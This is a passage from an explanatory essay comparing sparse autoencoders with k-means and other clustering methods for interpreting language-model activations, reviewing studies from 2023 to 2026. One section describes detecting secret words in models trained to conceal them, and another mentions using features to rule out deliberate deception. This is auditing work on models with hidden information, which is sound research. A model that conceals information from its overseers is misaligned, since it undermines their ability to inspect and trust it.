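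On average, dictionary atoms scored much higher than the baselines in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Scores varied greatly between atoms, ranging from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (mainly the number 5) among the first five in one dictionary.

They also tested whether the atoms affect the model's output, using sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied some atoms' weights from that run into the original one, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the "Vanessa" sentence. Getting equally close took fewer atoms, and smaller changes to the activations, than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty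 had no such advantage over principal components, so the penalty seems to matter.

The reconstructions lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted them for the activations in one layer of the smaller model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40 (higher perplexity means worse text prediction).

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied an even simpler model, a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units in the part they examined. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 atoms on eight billion activations, and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. Each autoencoder's encoder and decoder had separate weights.

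One of its atoms responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers set the atom's weight to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single unit matched the atom, and the unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

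The team had chosen this atom because it was easy to check. For a broader test, one author rated a sample of atoms and units at different levels of activity without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for atoms and 0 for units, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The rater worked on the project, which is a weakness, but automatic tests with Anthropic's language model Claude also favoured the atoms. Claude used descriptions of what activated each atom or unit to identify which tokens that atom or unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for atoms and 58% for units, where guessing would give 50%.

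Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that Elman's study and the BERT clustering study lacked. They shuffled the trained model's weights and learned a dictionary from the resulting activations. Many of its atoms responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The interpretable atoms in the trained model were therefore not just a product of the text.

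Replacing the hidden units' activations with reconstructed ones preserved 79% of the predictive benefit of this part of the model. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

### When a dictionary starts to resemble a clustering

Larger dictionaries divided features more finely. In a dictionary of 512 atoms, one atom covered text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms had three for base64: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred atoms for the word "the" in different contexts.

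Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*. They suggest that the model has families of very similar features, and that a small dictionary merges each family into one atom. That may be right, but the training objective alone could produce splitting. In the colour example, the code for "rojo" has a total weight of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A dictionary with 1,000 atoms could include a separate atom of length one for every combination, and the code would then have a single weight of √14, or about 3.7. Both codes rebuild the activation exactly, but the second has a lower penalty.

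With enough atoms, the sparsity penalty favours a code with one active atom per representation, which is a clustering. An autoencoder like Bricken and colleagues' could learn this code, because its encoder can have large weights and strict thresholds. An atom for "the" in mathematical writing might therefore be a basic part of the model's representation, or a combination of "the" and "mathematics" stored as one atom because that reduced the penalty. Researchers can't tell which from reading the examples that activate it.

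### Missing comparisons with k-means

None of these papers used k-means as a baseline in its main experiments. Cunningham and colleagues compared their atoms with the model's individual dimensions, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions where the data's distribution is far from a bell curve. Bricken and colleagues used the model's units and the model with shuffled weights as baselines. Yun and colleagues found BERT's individual dimensions meaningless and compared one atom with part-of-speech taggers. In work on images, Fel, Boutin and colleagues had evaluated k-means but not the sparse autoencoder.

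The results therefore don't show that sparse dictionaries are easier to understand than clusters. PCA is a fairly weak baseline, since k-means had also beaten it easily when Zhang and colleagues asked people to recognise concepts in image classifiers. ICA was a stronger baseline, and it did about as well as the sparse autoencoder by the fourth layer of the model Cunningham and colleagues studied.

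Bricken and colleagues tried one-hot activations inside the language model itself. They trained models in which only one hidden unit could be active at a time, hoping that each unit would have a single meaning, but the units still mixed unrelated features. Suppose four situations are equally common, each is followed by a different token, and the model has one on-off unit. If the unit detects only the first situation, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it detects either of the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed unit. The researchers point out that this argument about learning to predict text need not hold for methods that minimise squared error, as k-means does.

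### Reasons for the shift

The researchers who adopted sparse dictionaries explained why they preferred them to single units, tests for predefined concepts, or other ways of learning a dictionary, but not why they preferred them to clustering. That part of the history therefore requires some inference.

Yun and colleagues wanted to get beyond tests that "can only verify" structure a researcher already expects. Dalvi and colleagues turned to clustering for the same reason, so it doesn't favour sparse dictionaries over clustering. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues started from the problem that single units can have several meanings, and suggested superposition as the likely cause. Clustering whole vectors already avoids interpreting single units, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had recognised in 1987.

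A better reason to prefer dictionaries comes from these researchers' goal. Elhage and colleagues hoped to list every feature of a model, which might let someone show that the model would never deliberately deceive people. If features combine freely, a complete list of clusters would soon be too long to read, whereas a list of dictionary atoms might not be.

Scale was another stated reason for using autoencoders, but the comparison was with classical dictionary learning, not clustering. Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder partly because it can train on very large datasets, and partly because they worried that the classical methods were too powerful and might recover features that the model itself can't access. Ward's method could not have handled their eight billion activations, but k-means can process data in batches, so scale alone doesn't explain why they didn't try it.

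Atoms are also convenient for experiments. Bricken and colleagues list changing a model's behaviour as one use of a good dictionary, and Cunningham and colleagues traced an atom for closing parentheses back to atoms in earlier layers. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), cites work that uses sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model, to steer it towards refusing requests, and to search for documents.

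Clusters can provide directions too. In the colour example, subtracting the blue cluster's centroid from the red cluster's gives exactly 3 · (red − blue), because language and grammatical role average out. But the ten colour clusters give no direction for grammatical role. With 1,000 clusters, subtracting its cluster's centroid from "rojo" leaves nothing, whereas setting the "red" atom to zero leaves "Spanish" and "subject" in place. The same difficulty made Yu and colleagues' subtraction of BERT clusters hard to interpret.

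The last likely reason is that the turn to sparse dictionaries was partly the arrival of a new group of researchers who had never used clustering. Yun and colleagues cite the study of word senses in BERT by Coenen, Reif and colleagues, but Cunningham and colleagues cite no work on clustering activations. Their references lead back to sparse coding in neuroscience and to earlier attempts to understand single units. Meanwhile, the researchers who had clustered BERT's vectors continued to develop clustering methods until at least 2026. In vision, the turn was more a change of method by the same people, since some of the researchers behind CRAFT later worked on sparse autoencoders.

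### What readable features leave open

Superposition in large networks remains a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy models, but they wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks, and they listed a statistical test for superposition among the open questions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that even in toy models, the degree of superposition depends on weight decay, a common training setting that keeps a network's weights small.

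A unit can have several meanings without superposition. A network could represent ten features as perpendicular directions in ten dimensions, and each unit could still respond to all ten features if those directions don't line up with the units. Bricken and colleagues' one-hot models, where superposition was impossible, also had units with mixed meanings.

Interpretable atoms don't prove the hypothesis either, because Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer atoms than activation dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. The larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations better, which fits the hypothesis, but adding atoms would improve the reconstruction of almost any data.

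The similarity of features across different models is stronger evidence. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from different random weights, the typical atom's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its counterpart in the second model's dictionary. For units, the correlation was 0.46. Still, this shows only that both models learned similar structure from the same data, and clustering can pass such a test too, since NETtalk's retrained networks produced matching trees. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

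The weaker claim, that activations are sums of features, needs its own evidence. If a model's activations fell into 4,096 tight clumps, a sparse autoencoder could give each clump an atom, and people could still interpret those atoms. Researchers have to look at how atoms combine to tell the two cases apart. If activations are sums, the atom for "red" should be active for red things in every language, including in combinations absent from the training data, and changing its weight should change the colour the model predicts but not the language.

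## Clusters tested against sparse dictionaries, 2025–2026

Researchers began testing sparse dictionaries for language models against k-means in 2025, and Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with SAEs in the same period. Nearly all of these studies are preprints, and two of the tests appeared only as forum posts.

### Rebuilding activations

SAEs usually explain most of the variance in a model's activations. This supports the idea that activations are sums of features only if a method that doesn't add features together does clearly worse. In a weekend experiment described in a forum post, one researcher ran k-means on two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, using as many clusters as the SAEs had atoms (about 4,000 or 16,000). K-means explained 72–87% of the variance. Standard SAEs did about as well, while better SAE designs often exceeded 90%.

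The post originally claimed that k-means explained more of the variance, up to 90%, which only SAEs with over 100 active atoms could match. A reader who tried to reproduce this got 60% and found that the author had forgotten to subtract the mean when computing the total variance. That mistake can matter a lot. In the rectangle example, the squared distances to the mean add up to 104, but those to zero add up to 208, so using 208 as the total would make the bad split into top and bottom pairs seem to explain 52% of the variance instead of 4%. On the Pythia activations, the mistake made little difference. It mattered more that the author had used a different definition of explained variance from the one behind the SAE figures. The author then corrected the post.

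The same reader ran a quick check on GPT-2. K-means with 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active atoms. An SAE with four active atoms did about as well as k-means.

However, the SAE with 32 active atoms gives a much longer description. Picking one of 3,072 clusters takes about 12 bits, while picking 32 of 3,072 atoms takes about 250, and the SAE also records a weight for each atom. A longer description should reconstruct an activation better whether or not the activation is a sum of features. The post concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

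The author also tried k-means on random data and got 70–85%, but had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the figure. The figure can't be right for data that vary equally in all 512 directions. Choosing among 16,000 clusters conveys about 14 bits, and by a standard result of information theory, a 14-bit code can explain at most about 4% of the variance in new data of that kind. K-means can do somewhat better on the points it was fitted to. Random data could reach 80% if nearly all their variance lay in about ten directions. If Pythia's activations are similarly concentrated, k-means could explain most of their variance even if they formed no clumps. A random control with the same spread in each direction as the activations is therefore worth running properly.

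### Several clusters at once

*DB-KSVD* (2025), a preprint, tests a method that lies between k-means and the sparse autoencoder. KSVD is a 20-year-old algorithm for learning sparse dictionaries. Like k-means, it alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the atoms fixed and find a code for each activation that uses only a few of them.
2. Take the activations that use a given atom, subtract what the other atoms contribute, and replace the atom with the direction that best rebuilds the remainder. Do this for every atom.

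KSVD would be k-means if each code could use only one atom, always with weight one, because the best replacement for an atom in step 2 would then be the mean of the activations that use it. In a blog post about the work, Stanford AI Lab describes KSVD as a generalisation of k-means that assigns each sample to several clusters at once. KSVD has no encoder network.

A simple implementation of KSVD would need more than 30 days to learn a useful dictionary for a language model, according to Stanford AI Lab. The new batched version takes eight minutes. The researchers ran it on 2.6 million activations each from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. This was enough to learn a competitive dictionary, although Bricken and colleagues had used eight billion.

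*DB-KSVD* scores the dictionaries with SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025 to compare SAEs. The tests measure, among other things, how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, how well its atoms predict known properties of a text, and whether a language model can describe the atoms. The paper reports better results than the standard SAE on every measure except the descriptions and one of the prediction tests.

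The researchers suggest that two such different methods may perform alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. Alternatively, the encoder network may contribute little, and the performance may come from letting several atoms be active at once. The results support the claim about the encoder, but the researchers did not run ordinary k-means on the same tests, which would be needed to support the claim about active atoms.

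### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did test a one-hot clustering on benchmarks made for SAEs. This preprint asks how much of an SAE's usefulness a simpler method can provide. The method, Exemplar Partitioning, is a version of the leaders algorithm that Hawasly and colleagues had tried on BERT:

1. Take a sample of activations and compute a fixed centre, μ, for what they have in common.
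2. Replace every activation a with (a − μ) / |a − μ|, so that only its direction from the centre counts.
3. Measure the distances between pairs of activations in the sample, and set a threshold at a low percentile, p. With p = 1, about 1% of the pairs are closer than the threshold.
4. Go through a large set of activations once. Assign each one to the nearest *exemplar* if it lies within the threshold. Otherwise, make it a new exemplar.
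5. Stop when a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new exemplars.

Each exemplar defines a region containing all the activations closer to it than to any other exemplar. The user doesn't choose the number of regions directly, but it depends heavily on p. In the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. So this method, like k-means, doesn't determine how many concepts a model has.

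Exemplars are real activations, and they never move. Rumbelow doesn't use centroids at this stage because the mean of several activations may be a point that the model never produces, and because it shifts as a cluster grows. When she let the means move, some clusters drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data. She still stores the mean of each region for later use.

The method takes little compute because it needs only one pass and no training. One of her dictionaries used 3.6 million tokens, compared with four billion for a published SAE on the same model. This compares only the amount of text, since the two methods do different computations on each token.

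### Detecting known concepts

Rumbelow used AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), to test whether the regions correspond to recognisable concepts. It has 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", each with texts that contain the concept and texts that don't. A method scores each text, and the result is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

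For each concept, she used 144 labelled texts to pick the region that separated them best, then measured how well it separated 72 new texts. She used the same labelled texts for the SAE in the comparison. The table shows the average over all concepts for one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Direction fitted to the labelled texts | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, region means, p = 1 | 0.937 |
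| Classifier that counts words | 0.931 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.921 |
| SAE, best atom chosen with the labelled texts | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplars, p = 1 | 0.832 |
| SAE, atom whose description supplied the concept | 0.755 |

The clustering beat the SAE even though the benchmark's concepts come from descriptions of SAE atoms and the clustering had only 5,796 regions to pick from, compared with the SAE's 16,384 atoms. But 0.937 is the best score among ten configurations that Rumbelow compared on the same test texts. Five of the ten scored higher than the SAE, and five scored lower.

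The winning score is the highest cosine similarity between any token in the text and the region's mean, whether or not that token belongs to the region. The mean serves as a direction, much like an SAE atom, and the same token can score highly for several concepts. The result suggests that averaging neighbouring activations is a good way to find directions, but it doesn't show that one label per token is enough.

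The classifier that only counts words scored 0.931 without access to the model's activations, so vocabulary alone separates most of these texts. This limits what any method's score in the table can show about the model, and the 0.026 gap between the clustering and the SAE is weak evidence about which better describes what the model has learned.

Rumbelow did use one-hot labels in another test, from SAEBench. For each text, she calculated the share of its tokens in each region and trained a linear classifier on these shares to predict properties such as the text's topic, its sentiment or the profession of the person it describes. With 20,295 regions, the classifier reached 90.5% of the accuracy of one trained on the full activations averaged over each text, and with 203 regions it reached 82%.

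These percentages make the clusters look somewhat better than they are. The classifier on full activations was right 95.9% of the time, and 90.5% of that is about 87%, which means roughly three times as many errors. The test also lets a text belong partly to many regions, as ACE did with photographs. It can't show whether a single token's label preserves several of the token's properties.

She also looked for concepts without a list to pick from. Other researchers had trained 21 language models not to reveal a secret word, such as "moon". Rumbelow clustered activations from each of these models together with those of the original model, and looked for regions that contained only the trained model's activations. She then ranked the words in the model's vocabulary by how similar their vectors were to each region's mean. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the top four for at least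 one new region, and in two more the top words were related to it. However, she chose these regions knowing the secret word. A rule that considered only the two regions with the largest increase in activations found the word in 13 models. She didn't run an SAE on this task.

### K-means on photographs

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared k-means and SAEs on labelled photographs in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, a preprint mainly about how best to detect a concept once a researcher has a vector for it. They argue that only the few tokens (small patches, in an image) with the highest scores are reliable evidence of a concept, because most tokens that belong to the concept score no higher than tokens that don't.

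They clustered the patch vectors of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, into 1,000 clusters and used each centroid as a concept vector. A patch's score is the dot product of its vector and the centroid. For each labelled concept, such as "pizza" or "wood", they picked the cluster or SAE atom that detected it best in a separate set of photographs. The table shows the resulting F1 (maximum 1) when a photograph's score is the highest of its patch scores and when it is their average.

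| Photographs | k-means, highest patch | SAE, highest patch | k-means, average | SAE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.701 | 0.578 | 0.543 | 0.579 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.533 | 0.479 | 0.469 | 0.485 |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.614 | 0.670 |

K-means was well ahead when scoring used the highest patch, but the SAE was slightly ahead when it used the average. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that an SAE gains nothing from using the highest patch because its sparsity penalty has already removed weak responses.

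Even when each method uses its better rule, the comparison gives k-means an advantage. Goldberg and colleagues fitted the clusters to photographs from the same collection and chose the best of six layers for each concept, while the SAE was a ready-made one for a single late layer. They also tested both methods on text, but used k-means on two language models and SAEs on a third, so those scores can't be compared.

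Vectors trained on the labels did better than either, with 0.791 on COCO and 0.824 on Pascal. K-means came close on Pascal even though it used the labels only to choose among its clusters, not to form them.

### What one label hides

Some properties, such as grammatical role in the colour-word example, have only a small effect on an activation. Rumbelow's regions separate these properties only after all those with larger effects.

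She demonstrated this with 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", which contain a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. She clustered Gemma-2-2B's activations at the final colour. A coarse threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour (red, blue or yellow), and a finer one gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. No threshold gave a region containing all the prompts with blue in brackets and no others. Even finer thresholds began to split up prompts with the same pair.

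In another version, yellow appeared only in brackets. No region then stood for yellow, but at a fine threshold yellow still split the prompts ending in "red" into two groups and those ending in "blue" into two more, so the model clearly represented it. A person reading one region at a time would see two kinds of red and two kinds of blue, and would have to compare the regions to find out why.

The distances to other regions contain some of the missing information. With three regions, the second-nearest one always matched the colour in brackets. Rumbelow points out that being near both A and B is not the same as being a sum of A and B. This method also requires the weaker property to have a region, and yellow would have none in the version where it appears only in brackets.

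A single region label can be less useful for editing a model's activations than for classifying them. Rumbelow ran two further SAEBench tests on her dictionary of 203 regions, rebuilding each activation from the mean direction of a single region, scaled by a suitable weight. The rebuilt activations explained 53% of the variance. When the task was to change one attribute of an activation without changing the others, the edits scored 0.49 out of 1 for preserving the other attributes but only 0.06 for changing the intended one.

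She tested only this coarse dictionary and reports no SAE scores for comparison. A finer dictionary would reconstruct activations better but might not help with editing, because the mean of a small region combines even more attributes. These scores are the most direct evidence so far that clustering works poorly on combined properties in a real language model, whereas the colour prompts were designed to test for this problem.

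The regions and an SAE's atoms also seem to pick out different things. Rumbelow compared the tokens that scored highest for each. At best, about one region in five had a close counterpart among the 16,000 atoms, and at most 7% of the atoms had one among the regions. She notes that this doesn't prove either method misses the concepts found by the other. For example, a combination of two atoms might match a region that neither matches alone.

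### Readability

In 2026, another forum post compared how coherent the examples from clusters and SAE atoms were. Its author took a million activations from the 20th layer of Qwen2.5-7B, divided them into 64 clusters with k-means, and then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The first 64 included groups such as adjectives, place names and drug codes. A cluster of nouns first split into physical things and social or abstract things, and one of the physical groups contained nouns for spaces. Not every split made sense. One split among the verbs left forms of "to be" on both sides.

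The test resembled the intruder test for ACE, but the judge was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of people. It received two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters, and had to identify the single-cluster set. Each snippet had one token marked. The judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for atoms of an SAE trained on the same layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

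However, the examples came from pools of very different sizes, as the author acknowledges. At the coarsest level, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so the 20 nearest the centroid were the top 0.01%. Even with 2,048 clusters, each had about 5,000 candidates. The SAE's 65,536 atoms had an average of only 39 each, so the 20 strongest were about half of them. The weaker examples of an SAE atom are often hard to interpret, and this alone might explain the gap. A fairer test would take snippets from the same percentile for both methods, or give the SAE far more text.

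A high score is also easy to get. A judge would immediately recognise a cluster containing only the word "in", but one could form such a group without running the model. Several of the clusters did consist of "in", but in different contexts. One had it after verbs, another in medical texts and a third at the start of sentences. These distinctions don't raise the score, because the test compares a cluster with a random mixture and not with its nearest neighbours.

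The author also intervened on the model. In a prompt that ended with the line of code "import java", they replaced the last activation with one that pointed towards the centroid of a different cluster, which contained mostly the word "org" in similar lines. The model then continued as if the line had said "org". In the other published example, using a centroid for full stops made the model start a new sentence in the middle of an old one.

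These two cases show that a centroid can be a usable activation, which was in doubt for BERT because of the voids between its word senses. The edit replaced everything about the activation except its distance from the overall mean, so it's unclear which property of the cluster mattered.

The author traces the idea to Elman and names Rumbelow's preprint as the closest work, but says they know of no earlier research that used clustering to discover features in language models. This overlooks the earlier clusterings of BERT and Llama-2. Rumbelow doesn't cite the BERT work either, although Goldberg and colleagues do. Some researchers now comparing clusters with SAEs seem to have rediscovered the method.

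### Finding the same concepts again

If a method finds different concepts each time it runs, a researcher can't treat any one list of them as a description of the model. K-means had done well at finding the same concepts across runs in image classifiers. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported the problem for SAEs in a preprint titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, changes the atoms. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that two SAEs may perform equally well and still have different atoms.

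Exemplar Partitioning has a similar weakness because the first activation to arrive in an area becomes its exemplar. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same data in five different orders, matched their regions one to one, and measured the cosine similarity between the means of matched regions. To predict which regions would reappear, she gave each one the score

D = log₁₀(n c²),

where n is the number of activations in the region and c is their coherence. Coherence is the length of the average of the members' direction vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. A region with 100 members and a coherence of 0.9 scores 1.91, about the same as one with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.3.

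The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average similarity of 0.80–0.83 with their matches, while the lowest-scoring fifth had 0.59–0.62. A researcher can therefore set aside the least stable regions after building only one dictionary. Most of the score's predictive power comes from region size, n. The full score had a correlation of about 0.68 with stability, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for the logarithm of n alone. Rumbelow didn't apply the same measure to SAEs, so her results don't show which method is more stable.

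A dictionary can be unstable without being wrong. The preprint *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts are curves or surfaces in activation space, not single directions. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centroid for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed gradually too.

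An SAE can represent such a circle in two ways. A small group of atoms can span the circle's plane, with the same atoms active for every day and only their weights changing. Or each atom can cover a short stretch of the circle, which Bhalla and colleagues call *tiling*. They find that real SAEs tend to mix the two. An atom that covers one stretch works much like a cluster, so a dictionary and a clustering can be locally equivalent.

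Bhalla and colleagues offer tiling as an explanation for the variation between seeds, though they don't claim it accounts for all of it. If eight atoms cover a circle evenly, rotating them all by half a step gives eight different atoms that cover it equally well, and nothing in training favors either set. Rumbelow makes the same point about clusters, arguing that any boundary between regions is arbitrary where activations are spread evenly.

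### Combining clusters and directions

Archetypal SAE (2025) borrows from both clustering and sparse dictionaries. It keeps the sparse code but requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. A cluster centroid is also such an average, with equal weights for the cluster's members and zero for all other activations. The requirement is meant to make dictionaries more stable, because it stops training from placing atoms in directions where the model has no activations.

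Shafran and colleagues (2026) start from the clustering side. In the preprint *From Directions to Regions*, they use mixtures of factor analysers, a statistical model that gives each region a centroid and a few directions of its own. An activation x in region k is then approximately

x ≈ m_k + W_k z,

where m_k is the centroid, the columns of W_k are the local directions, and z contains the weights on those directions.

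The rectangle example needs only two regions with one local direction each. The left region has centroid (0,1), the right region has centroid (10,1), and both have the local direction (0,1). Adding this direction to each centroid with a weight of −1 or 1 reconstructs all four corners exactly.

But the method has learned "high" twice, once on the left and once on the right, whereas a sparse dictionary would store it once. A researcher has to notice that the two directions mean the same thing. Separate directions help only if the property really has different directions in different regions, as the step from one day to the next does at different points on a circle.
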